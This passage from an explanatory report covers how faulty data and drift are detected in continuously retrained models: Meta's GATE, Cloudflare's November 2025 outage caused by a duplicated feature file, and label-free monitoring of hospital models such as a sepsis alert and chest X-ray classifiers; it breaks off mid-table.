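They next developed GATE, which first summarizes each day's data with six statistics per feature: completeness, the mean, the standard deviation, the approximate number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day. With 20,000 features, this reduces several petabytes of data to 120,000 numbers.

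GATE then uses about a month of these summaries to group features whose statistics tend to rise and fall together. Each feature belongs to only one group. To choose the number of groups, GATE calculates how many independent patterns would account for 95% of the variation in the statistics.

The third step is to convert each statistic into a z-score, which measures how unusual it is compared with the past week:

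z = (today's value − mean of the past 7 days) / standard deviation over those days

If a feature's completeness has averaged 95% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and today it is 80%, its z-score is −15. GATE takes the absolute value of each z-score and averages them within each group of features that move together, so a hundred such features count as one group instead of triggering a hundred alarms.

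Each day now has six numbers per group. GATE measures the distance between today's numbers and those of earlier days, leaving out days already known to be corrupted, and averages the distances to the nearest days. This allows for weekly patterns. A Saturday may look unusual compared with the past seven days but resemble earlier Saturdays, so its average distance is small. If the average distance is much larger than it has recently been, GATE raises an alert, which is a reason to keep the retrained model out of production.

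GATE then helps engineers find the fault by ranking the groups, and the features within each group, by how abnormal they are. In one incident, a model with more than 10,000 features had been performing badly for several days, and nobody had found the cause. Most of the features had at least one abnormal statistic, so listing those features didn't help. Many of the features in the group GATE ranked most abnormal had names related to audio, which led the engineers to a bug in the sound.

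Averaging within groups reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a fault. If one feature in a group of 100 has a z-score of 15 and the rest have ordinary scores of 0.8, the group's average is only 0.94. Shankar and colleagues write that a bug typically breaks a single feature. GATE is therefore better suited to faults that affect many related features, as in the audio incident. It also doesn't account for how much each feature matters to the model, so it could miss a fault in one the model relies on heavily.

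The seven-day window can hide gradual faults. If a statistic rises by the same amount every day, with no random variation, its z-score is always 2, however large the rise. After a while the earlier days also have that score, so today's distance from them is close to zero. This is useful for a feature such as a video's total views, which normally keeps growing. But a bug that spreads to the same number of additional users each day would also come to look normal.

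### Results on two pipelines

The models in both Instagram pipelines predict whether a user will click on a recommended item, and Meta retrains them several times a week. The first dataset covers 5 June to 5 July 2022, and the second 15 July to 15 August. The researchers counted a day as a failure if the model's loss (its penalty for inaccurate predictions) rose too far above the seven-day average, if its predicted probabilities were too far from actual click rates, or if clicks fell too far below their seven-day average. They repeated the analysis at three levels of severity:

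| Level | Rise in loss | Calibration error | Fall in clicks | Failures, first dataset | Failures, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 33% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 23% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 44% |

They compared their methods with one that Redyuk and colleagues published in 2021. That method also looks for similar past days, but it treats all features alike and rescales each day's statistics relative to one another. In the paper's example, one feature's mean falls from 284,448 to 300 between two days while another's stays at 1,993. Rescaling each day's statistics to a range of 0 to 1 moves the unchanged mean from 0.007 to 1, so the engineer may investigate the wrong feature.

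The results below are for the best of the new methods relative to the older one, averaged over the three levels:

| Dataset | Precision at 90% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.9 times as high | 2.3 times as high |
| Second | 1.3 times as high | 0.9 times as high |

On the first dataset, GATE's precision at 90% recall was about twice that of the other methods at levels 1 and 2, and the Wasserstein-1 test matched it at level 3. On the second, GATE had the highest precision at 90% recall at every level, with one tie, but the older method had the best average precision. GATE detects unusual days, and failures were not unusual in the second dataset because they occurred on about half of all days. There was also less room for improvement, since an alert every day would already have had a precision of 44 to 59%, and a perfect method could only have roughly doubled that. Shankar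 and colleagues suggest that the older method may be preferable where failures are this common, but say that most of Meta's pipelines fail less often.

The evidence comes from only about 60 days, all in one summer. At level 3, the first dataset had about five failures, so a method had to catch all of them to reach 90% recall. A few extra false alarms would have changed its precision considerably. The measure also relies on a threshold chosen in hindsight, whereas a working gate needs one in advance.

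The definition of failure depends on thresholds that people chose. Clicks can fall for reasons other than faulty data, although an engineer confirmed that the days counted as failures had problems that needed fixing. Shankar and colleagues report that GATE reduced alert fatigue, but not how many bad updates it stopped. They also did not test it against deliberate attempts to get harmful data past it.

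GATE is fast enough for daily use. It scores a day's data in about 5 seconds, or 50 if it also has to regroup the features. But it needs at least a week of history before its alerts are useful. For a pipeline with few features, the researchers suggest that a simple completeness check may be better.

### Later results from production systems

Meta has automated several of these checks in its advertising business. Meta (2024) describes Snapshot Validator, which tests each new version of a model on holdout data before that version reaches users. It covers more than 90% of the models that rank ads, and Meta credits it with reducing corrupted versions by 74% in two years. Meta does not explain how it counts corrupted versions, and both the test and the count could miss a fault that also affected the holdout data. Separate Meta systems disable abnormal features and keep models from learning from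 abnormal training data.

Instagram also began to monitor the accuracy of live predictions. By May 2025 it had more than 1,000 models, and Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that quality problems had gone unnoticed, partly because teams had no consistent way to measure model quality. One of the new measures is calibration, the predicted click rate divided by the actual rate. In the example of the halved listening times, a similar ratio would be 0.5 when the bug appears, 1 after the model retrains on faulty data, and 2 after engineers fix the bug. Monitoring this ratio would reveal both drops in performance but not the faulty retraining between them. The other measure, normalised entropy, compares the model's loss with the loss from always predicting the average click rate. Since introducing these measures, teams have found previously hidden faults. However, this kind of monitoring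 detects a fault only after users have received bad predictions, and it needs outcomes that arrive quickly, as clicks do.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, from October 2025, describes how the company tries to find problems before a new model affects anyone. In shadow testing, the new model makes predictions on live data alongside the current one, but users see only the current model's results. More than 75% of Uber's critical online uses had adopted shadow testing. In the listening example, the retrained model's predictions would be twice as high as the current model's, which should trigger an alert, though the comparison wouldn't show which model was right. After testing, Uber gives the new model a small share of traffic and rolls back automatically if measures such as the error rate pass a threshold. Uber reports that it now detects declines within hours, when they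 once lasted for days.

None of these systems directly predicts how much a particular fault will harm the model. One clue is how much the model relies on the faulty feature. Shankar and colleagues rejected weighting alerts by feature importance because it required too many resources at Meta's scale and because importance changes as models retrain. *FORTE* (2026) describes a system that measures importance on a schedule by altering one feature at a time in test data and recording how the model's performance changes. One generally high-ranked feature moved sharply in the ranking near the end of the measurement period, so fixed weights would have become outdated.

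In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the harm before outcomes are known. They use a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If users listen less, more of them are likely to leave. A database error that replaces some users' activity with zeros may produce similar data, but it doesn't make those users more likely to leave.

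The researchers simulated both cases and tested two existing ways to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to older examples that resemble the new data, and so assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport matches new records to older ones and keeps the old outcomes, and so assumes that only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate, along with the error from simply assuming that the score has stayed the same:

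| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity became zero for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method helped only when its assumption was correct. When both changes occurred, both methods did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues instead use records from the pipeline, such as a log of which database matches failed, to reproduce the fault in older data with known outcomes. They also adjust for changes among the users. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, their method generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of the benefit of a repair. But it can reproduce only faults that the pipeline records, and may still mistake an unrecorded bug for a change in what users do.

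## Cloudflare: a faulty feature file in November 2025

Faulty data only worsened Instagram's recommendations, but on 18 November 2025 a faulty file took many websites offline. The websites all relied on Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), traced the failure to duplicate entries in a list of model features.

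### A file rebuilt every five minutes

Cloudflare's Bot Management service uses a machine learning model to give each request a score from 1 to 99. A low score means the request probably came from a bot. Customers write rules that use the score, for example to block likely bots. A configuration file lists the features the model uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new version to its whole network. Prince calls this speed critical because attackers change tactics quickly.

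The account describes the features being refreshed, but not the model relearning its weights. Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models*, a list of releases, suggests that it was not, since version 8 came out in the second quarter of 2024 and version 9 a year later. But the file raises the same validation problem as training data in a continuously learning system, because 288 new versions of the file reached a live model automatically every day.

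### From a permission change to a crash

The query ran on ClickHouse, a database system that splits large tables across many machines. At Cloudflare, a database called "default" gives users a combined view of each table, and another called "r0" holds the underlying pieces. The query retrieved the name and type of every column in a table of request features but did not specify a database. This did no harm as long as the query had access only to the columns in "default".

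At 11:05 UTC, engineers began rolling out a change that made the columns in "r0" visible as well. They wanted queries to run under each user's account instead of a shared one, so that one user's bad query could not affect other users. The query that built the feature file then returned columns from both databases, so its results contained duplicates.

The software that read the file accepted at most 200 features because it reserved memory for them in advance. The model used about 60, so the limit seemed generous, but the faulty file exceeded it. Prince's figures don't fully explain how. His account says both that the file doubled in size and that the number of rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, and the limit would not have caught the duplicates at that number.

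The limit detected the oversized file, but the code treated the resulting error as something that could never happen. The program therefore crashed instead of keeping the file it had used a few minutes earlier.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the failing software |
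| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Prince gives two times for the start of the outage, 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30. By the timeline, detection took three minutes and finding the cause took another two hours. The engineers then needed almost an hour to repair the service, because they had to put an old file into the distribution queue by hand and restart the software across the network.

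### Loud and silent failure

The same file caused both loud failures, which produce errors that people or monitors notice at once, and silent failures, which produce output that looks valid but is wrong. It caused both kinds because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one.

The new proxy crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* defines zero as "not computed" and warns that it does not mean a request is safe or human. But customers' rules compare scores as numbers, so they can treat zero as a real score. This is the same problem as the −1 in Google's pipeline.

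The effect therefore depended on how each customer had written the rule. Suppose one website blocks every score below 30 and another blocks scores from 1 to 29. The two rules normally do almost the same thing, but when every score is zero, the first website blocks every visitor and the second lets in every bot. Prince reports only wrongly blocked visitors. Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

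For many customers, the silent failure did less harm than the crash. At 13:05 the engineers moved two internal services back to an older version of the proxy, where the same fault had smaller effects. But the crash was easy to detect. If the whole network had run the old proxy, a monitor that counted error pages would not have detected the fault. Finding it would have required a check on the scores themselves, such as an alert for a sudden rise in the share of zeros. A silent failure can also last longer in a continuously learning system, because the wrong outputs may end up in the training data, whereas a crashed proxy produces no scores to learn from.

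### Why engineers suspected an attack

The errors came and went, which Prince describes as very unusual for an internal fault. This happened because the permission change was rolled out gradually across the database cluster. If the query ran on a part that already had the change, it produced a bad file. Otherwise it produced a good one, and the network recovered. If the query landed on a part at random, then when half the cluster had the change, each new file had an even chance of being bad, and the network would have switched between working and failing about every ten minutes. The errors became constant only once the change had reached every part of the cluster.

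Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. The page runs on other companies' infrastructure and does not depend on Cloudflare, so some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. Cloudflare had also faced a series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices. Prince wrote in an internal chat, "I worry this is the big botnet flexing" (Brodkin, 2025, *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*).

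These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they delayed the team. Until 13:05 it investigated high traffic and errors in a storage service, and tried to relieve the service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Neither step could repair the feature file. A record of which part of the database had produced each file would have helped much more, because the bad files all came from parts with the new permissions. The data stream experiments below address the wider problem of telling attacks from accidents.

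The permission change was rolled out in stages, which made the fault harder to recognise. Each bad file went to the whole network at once, so there was no unaffected group of machines to compare with. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* (Means) describes an earlier, silent failure in which an update wrongly flagged legitimate traffic as bots. Accuracy on home internet connections fell in one group of data centres after another, in the same order in which they received a software release. Because that release was staged, the engineers could trace the failure to it and reverse it before it reached most of the data centres.

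### Checks that could have stopped the file

Several simple checks would have caught the faulty file before it reached customers. Most of these checks would have added very little delay, because a program can read a list of a few hundred names almost instantly.

| Check | What it would have found | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature name is unique | Repeated names | Under a second |
| The number of features is within the limit | More than 200 features | Under a second |
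| The file resembles the last accepted one | A sudden doubling in size | Under a second, unless a person must approve a real change |
| Both proxies can use the file | A crash in one and zero scores in the other | Seconds |
| Staged release | Errors on the first machines to receive it | Minutes to hours |

The first two are ordinary schema rules like those Google's system applies. The comparison has to use the last accepted file, not the last one produced. Otherwise a bad file would become the standard for the next, as can happen with Google's batches. The comparison would also raise a false alarm whenever engineers added many features on purpose, but this would do little harm, since the network could use the old file until someone approved the new one. A trial run on the old proxy would have to check the scores, because the program itself did not fail.

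Somebody has to think of each of these rules in advance. A staged release can reveal faults that nobody expected, but it is the only one of these checks that takes much time. Suppose Cloudflare sent each file to 1% of its machines, then 10%, then 50%, and waited five minutes after each step. The last machines would get each file 15 minutes late. Newer files could move through the earlier stages in the meantime, so the network would still get an update every five minutes, but attackers would have an extra 15 minutes before a new defence covered every website.

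Five minutes is enough to notice a crash, but a slight rise in wrongly blocked visitors might take hours to show up, because detecting it requires many requests whose true origin (human or bot) is known. Longer stages would catch more of these faults but would also leave the defences further out of date.

Cloudflare's view of this trade-off changed after the outage. *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan the company published a month later, describes near-instant changes as often useful but rarely necessary. At the time of the outage, a configuration change reached 90% of servers within seconds. New software versions went first to employees, then to customers on the free plan and then to everyone else, with an automatic rollback if something went wrong. The feature file counted as configuration, so it skipped these stages, although it could stop the software as effectively as a bug in the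 code.

### What Cloudflare promised and did

On the day of the outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning off features quickly, stop error reports from using up computing power, and review how each part of its proxy can fail.

A second outage came before this work was finished. Cloudflare (2025) reported that on 5 December its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, popular software for building websites. They released the protection gradually, but turned off an incompatible testing tool through a system that reaches every server within seconds. That triggered an old bug, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes. This time the failure affected only the old proxy.

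The engineers had used a kill switch, the type of safeguard Prince had promised more of. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), a reliability engineer's commentary, supports such switches but points out that every safeguard adds complexity and can therefore fail in new ways.

After the December outage, Cloudflare promised to change its software so that it would return to a known good state or let traffic through without a score when a file is corrupt or has too many features. Engineers call letting traffic through "failing open" and blocking it "failing closed". Failing open would have kept websites online in November, but it leaves them without bot detection and gives attackers a reason to try to break the file. Failing closed can also weaken security, because customers may remove the protection themselves to get back online. Krebs on Security (2025) lists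 questions for affected companies, including which emergency routing changes they made and whether they plan to undo them.

The repair programme then caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task meant to delete internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The task's request left a value blank, so the server returned every customer's address blocks instead of only those awaiting deletion. As in November, a query returned more than expected and the next program acted on the result. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it. It worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage, but full recovery took more than six hours. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker to stop changes that are too fast or too broad.

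In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. A new system called Snapstone releases most configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and automatically reverses changes that cause trouble. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, and fails open only if there is no old file. Cloudflare also adopted a rule against the coding shortcut that caused the November crash, and AI reviewers check all its code against such rules.

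Cloudflare says the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible for a crash, but whether a staged release would catch a silent failure depends on what the monitoring measures. If it counted only error pages, a file that set every score to zero could pass through every stage. There is also little evidence yet of how well staging works for a file that changes as often as the feature file. Cloudflare's example is a system that started more than 50 staged releases in a week, whereas a file rebuilt every five minutes has 2,016 versions a week.

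The model itself now also changes more often. In August 2026, Chris Pope announced in *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* that the model retrains continuously on live traffic and that new weights reach the network without a scheduled release. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes the retraining only as more frequent than before. Cloudflare first runs each new version in shadow mode, as Uber does with new models, and also monitors how many visitors pass the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. It then releases the version gradually and can roll it back.

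Shadow mode works well for finding a badly trained model, but less well for finding a faulty feature file. If both models read the same faulty file, both may give wrong scores, and comparing them may show no difference. The test results are more useful in this case because they do not come from the feature file. If many visitors with low scores pass the test, the model is probably mistaking people for bots.

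## Hospital models: detecting decline before outcomes are known

Instagram can quickly tell whether a user clicked on a recommended item, but a hospital may wait days or weeks to learn whether a patient was as ill as a model predicted. Treatment in the meantime can change the outcome. Until the outcome is known, staff can monitor only the model's inputs and predictions.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

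In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was developed by the software company Epic Systems and used in many hospitals. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame spurious alerts on changes in patients due to COVID-19. The pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model faced concept drift as well as a change in its inputs.

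The hospital's committee for clinical AI turned the model off three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived. The committee was responding to nurses' reports of too many alerts, not to an automatic check.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and the model flagged 953 of them. Three weeks after the first case, they had 6,634 patients, but the model flagged 1,363, 43% more than before.

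The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer healthy patients. If that had been the only change, and none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients flagged would have risen from 9% to 14%. It rose to 21%. The remaining patients may also have been sicker, in which case some of the extra alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their counts confirm the nurses' complaint but do not show that the model had become worse at recognising sepsis.

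As with flu in the earlier example, a larger share of the alerts will also be false when sepsis becomes rarer, even if the model recognises it as well as before. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that a newer model's performance closely followed the rate of sepsis in each group of patients, and that a low share of its alerts were correct.

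### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could detect the arrival of COVID-19 from chest X-rays alone. They used 239,235 images of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions, such as pneumonia.

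The researchers compared later images with earlier ones in three ways. An image detector compared the 512 numbers to which a neural network had compressed each X-ray, an output detector compared the classifier's 14 predictions, and a combined detector used both. To study the pandemic, they repeatedly drew 500 images from each of two periods, usually 30 days long and 30 days apart.

The combined detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and also detected the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the conditions, barely changed.

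Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor indicator of data drift. The drift alarm was also a poor indicator of performance, which matters more for a gate that decides whether to block updates. If the hospital had blocked updates whenever the detector fired, it would have blocked them while the classifier seemed to work as well as before.

The stable score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. None of the 14 conditions was COVID-19, so failing to recognise it could not lower the score. Averaging can also hide a decline. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions changed more. A program had also extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. If a new disease changes how radiologists write, the program may make new mistakes, making the measured performance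 unreliable.

Kore and colleagues also warn against auditing a fixed mix of patients. Suppose a model errs on 5% of men and 25% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month. The audit shows an error rate of 7%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true rate rises to 23%, but the audit still shows 7%. A drift alarm would alert the hospital to the need to change the audit.

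### How the tests compare two groups

These detectors rely on two-sample tests, the kind of significance test that Instagram ran on one feature at a time. An X-ray has thousands of pixels that mean little individually, so Kore and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole images through a measure of similarity:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

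Suppose pairs of old images have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs of new images 0.62, and pairs of one old and one new image 0.55. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To judge whether this is unusually large, the software pools the images, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps a thousand times. If only ten of the thousand splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01, and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm.

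The result depends on what the test compares:

| Data compared | What the test can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Any change in the inputs, given enough data | Small changes among thousands of pixels |
| Learned representation | Changes in patterns that a neural network extracts | Changes that the compression removes |
| Model outputs | Changes that affect the predictions | Changes that leave the predictions as they were |

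Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an influential comparison of these options in *Failing Loudly*. They used two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, for example by adding noise, and also removed images of one class. Each test received between 10 and 10,000 images. They compressed each photograph's 3,072 numbers to 32 or replaced them with the classifier's ten outputs.

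Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall. The theory behind this method covers only label shift, but the method also detected many other shifts. Rabanser and colleagues did not offer it as a defence against attackers. Many different inputs produce the same output, so an attacker could change the inputs without the test detecting it.

Detection depends heavily on the number of patients. In a simulation by Kore and colleagues, the combined detector compared 4,000 images with another 4,000 and raised an alarm when men replaced 40% of the new sample. With 500 images in each sample, it never raised one. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

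Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with people aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for people aged 65 and over. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on such a detector might notice an increase in young patients long before an equally large increase in older ones.

It is also hard to predict which changes a test for data shift will detect. Finlayson and colleagues list a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to look for heart damage, among the changes that can disrupt a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found no data shift when two hospitals adopted such a test. At another hospital, it found a shift caused by changes in the number of D-dimer and BNP tests, which help diagnose blood clots and heart failure.

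### A detectable change can be harmless

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made changes that a detector could see but that could not affect the predictions. Their chest X-ray classifiers represented each image with 1,024 numbers, and a final layer turned these into predictions. For the five conditions in the study, the calculation was

z = Wh + b

where h is the representation, z the five scores before conversion to probabilities, and W and b fixed weights. Five scores can respond to at most five independent directions in h. In the remaining 1,019, a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, and so W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. The researchers shifted the representations along such directions six times. A detector that monitored the representation raised an alarm every time, and one that monitored the outputs never did.

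The study also tested 30 ordinary image changes, such as blur and lower contrast, on two classifiers. The representation detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. The change in the average prediction best predicted how much the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) would worsen, but a representation measure best predicted a fall in AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before it chooses a detector.

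The image changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the quality standard set in advance, so the alarm rates are limited evidence of what would happen in a working hospital. The result about the ignored directions, however, follows from algebra and doesn't depend on the classifier's quality.

### Identical data with different illness rates

The opposite failure is more serious. A model can get much worse while its inputs and predictions stay the same. Suppose Hospitals A and B use the same model and have the same mix of patients, as far as the model's inputs show. The model flags 10% of patients in each hospital, but 80% of the flagged patients are ill in Hospital A and only 20% in Hospital B.

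A monitor without labels receives the inputs and anything it can compute from them, including predictions, confidence scores and representations. Call all of this Z. Because the inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals, so does Z:

P_A(Z) = P_B(Z)

The monitor raises an alarm for certain values of Z, so the chance of an alarm must also be the same:

P_A(alarm) = P_B(alarm)

If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm in Hospital A, it has only a 5% chance of detecting the failure in Hospital B. More patients, a better representation or a second model's predictions will not help, because they add no information that differs between the hospitals.

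A few labels solve the problem. Suppose each hospital finds out how many of ten randomly chosen flagged patients are ill, and raises an alarm if the number is five or fewer. The chance of a false alarm in Hospital A is about 3%, and the chance of detecting the failure in Hospital B is over 99%.

Such a difference can arise when something outside the model's inputs changes. Finlayson and colleagues mention statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease and have made older risk models inaccurate. If a model's inputs don't record statin use, the model may give the same prediction for two patients whose risks now differ.

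In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. Suppose we know the full distribution of the old inputs and labels, and of the new inputs. We can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if this knowledge and the stated assumptions leave one possibility for P(y|x), the probability of each label given an input. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for methods that give a set of possible labels and are designed to include the correct one at a guaranteed rate for every class.

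### Assumptions that make detection possible

Two common assumptions are covariate shift, under which P(y|x) stays the same, and label shift, under which P(x|y) stays the same. Either can make it possible to estimate the new error rate without new labels, but the two assumptions can lead to very different estimates for the same data.

In the flu example, 5% of patients have flu at first. Even those with both fever and cough probably don't have it, so a model that picks the likelier answer always predicts no flu. Now the share of patients with both symptoms rises from 13.5% to 31%:

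| | Before | After, assuming covariate shift | After, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with both symptoms | 13.5% | 31% | 31% |
| Chance of flu with both symptoms | 30% | 30% | 77% |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 10% | 30% |

The hospital sees the same symptoms and predictions in both scenarios. To choose between 10% and 30%, it needs either labels or outside knowledge, such as news of an epidemic. Covariate shift also requires that the old data include every kind of patient in the new data. A disease with unfamiliar symptoms would break that condition.

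Garg and colleagues propose a third approach, based on the model's confidence. Suppose the model errs on 10% of old test cases, and its confidence is below 0.7 on the same percentage of old test cases. If 18% of new cases fall below 0.7, the method estimates an error rate of 18%. In tests on many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still roughly equals the error rate, and it would give the same estimate for Hospital A and Hospital B.

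### Disagreement between models

Another approach creates alternative versions of a model that fit the old data about equally well. If they begin to disagree with the model on new patients, the old data probably did not determine what to predict for such patients, and the model's predictions may be unreliable.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M. Its model has a probabilistic final layer, from which the software can draw many alternative predictions for the same patient. Before deployment, the software takes a random group of m old patients and draws K alternative sets of predictions. For each set k, it calculates the share that differ from the model's own:

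disagreement_k = (number of patients with a different prediction) / m

The method records the highest of the K rates and repeats the process with many groups. After deployment, it calculates the same maximum for a group of new patients. If the chosen false alarm rate is 10% and nine in ten of the old groups had a maximum below 12%, a new group with a maximum of 19% triggers an alarm. The method requires no labels or training data after deployment, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

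The researchers tested D3M on three datasets on which models were known to get worse. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the decline. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and fine-tunes models during monitoring. The output test is the one that did well in *Failing Loudly*.

| Dataset and change | Cases per test | D3M | Detectron | Output test |
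|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs, newly collected set | 10 | 40% | 37% | 7% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides, different hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M was competitive with Detectron and usually far better than the output test. But its results on the heart data were erratic. With 50 patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so a hospital could not count on getting the average rate.

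Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and tested it on data from each half-year that followed. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Performance fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the other methods.

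The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same, which excludes the case of Hospital B. Even with that assumption, the proof that greater disagreement implies more errors has a gap. Its first condition is that the total variation distance between old and new patients, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most κ. Its second is that disagreement with an alternative model rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a bound on the models' original error. But disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. If κ is 10 percentage points, disagreement would have to rise by at least 20 points but can rise by no more than 10. The evidence that D3M detects errors, and not just disagreement, therefore has to come from the experiments.

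Nguyen and colleagues themselves describe another failure, which occurs when the alternative models can already disagree with the original model as much on old patients as on new ones. The detection rate then falls to roughly the false alarm rate, however many patients the hospital adds. This failure is more likely when the original model is poor.

D3M's reference rates are also specific to one version of the model. A continuously learning system would have to recalculate them after every update, using recent data that might contain the fault D3M is meant to detect.

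### Combining a few labels with many predictions

The method of Zhang and colleagues, prediction-powered risk monitoring, uses a small number of new labels and so avoids assumptions about how the data have changed. It tracks the running risk, the average of the model's expected loss R at each time step since deployment:

R̄_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t) / t

The model's risk before deployment is R_0, and the operator chooses a tolerance ε_tol. With an R_0 of 10% error and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a shift is harmful if it pushes the running risk above 15%.

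A few labels give only a rough estimate of the risk. The method therefore has a second model, such as a large language model, label many more cases, and uses the true labels to correct its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimate for one time step is:

risk = (apparent error on unlabelled cases) + (true error on labelled cases − apparent error on labelled cases)

"Apparent error" means the error rate if the second model's labels are treated as correct. Suppose it is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 10% on the labelled ones, where the true error is 15%. The apparent error is 5 points too low on the labelled cases, so adding 5 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is bad, but a bad model adds noise, so the full method adjusts how much weight its labels get.

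The method then calculates U_0, a cautious upper limit on the original risk, and L_t, a cautious lower limit on the running risk. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U_0 + ε_tol

The limits allow for the fact that the monitor checks repeatedly. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated on fresh data every day for 30 days, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

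P(at least one false alarm, at any time) ≤ δ

In the experiments, δ was usually 25%, which is high for a hospital that wants to run many monitors. Lowering it would widen the limits and slow detection.

The researchers tested the method on image classification and on a language model answering questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step:

| Task | Running risk passes the tolerance | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
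|---|---|---|---|
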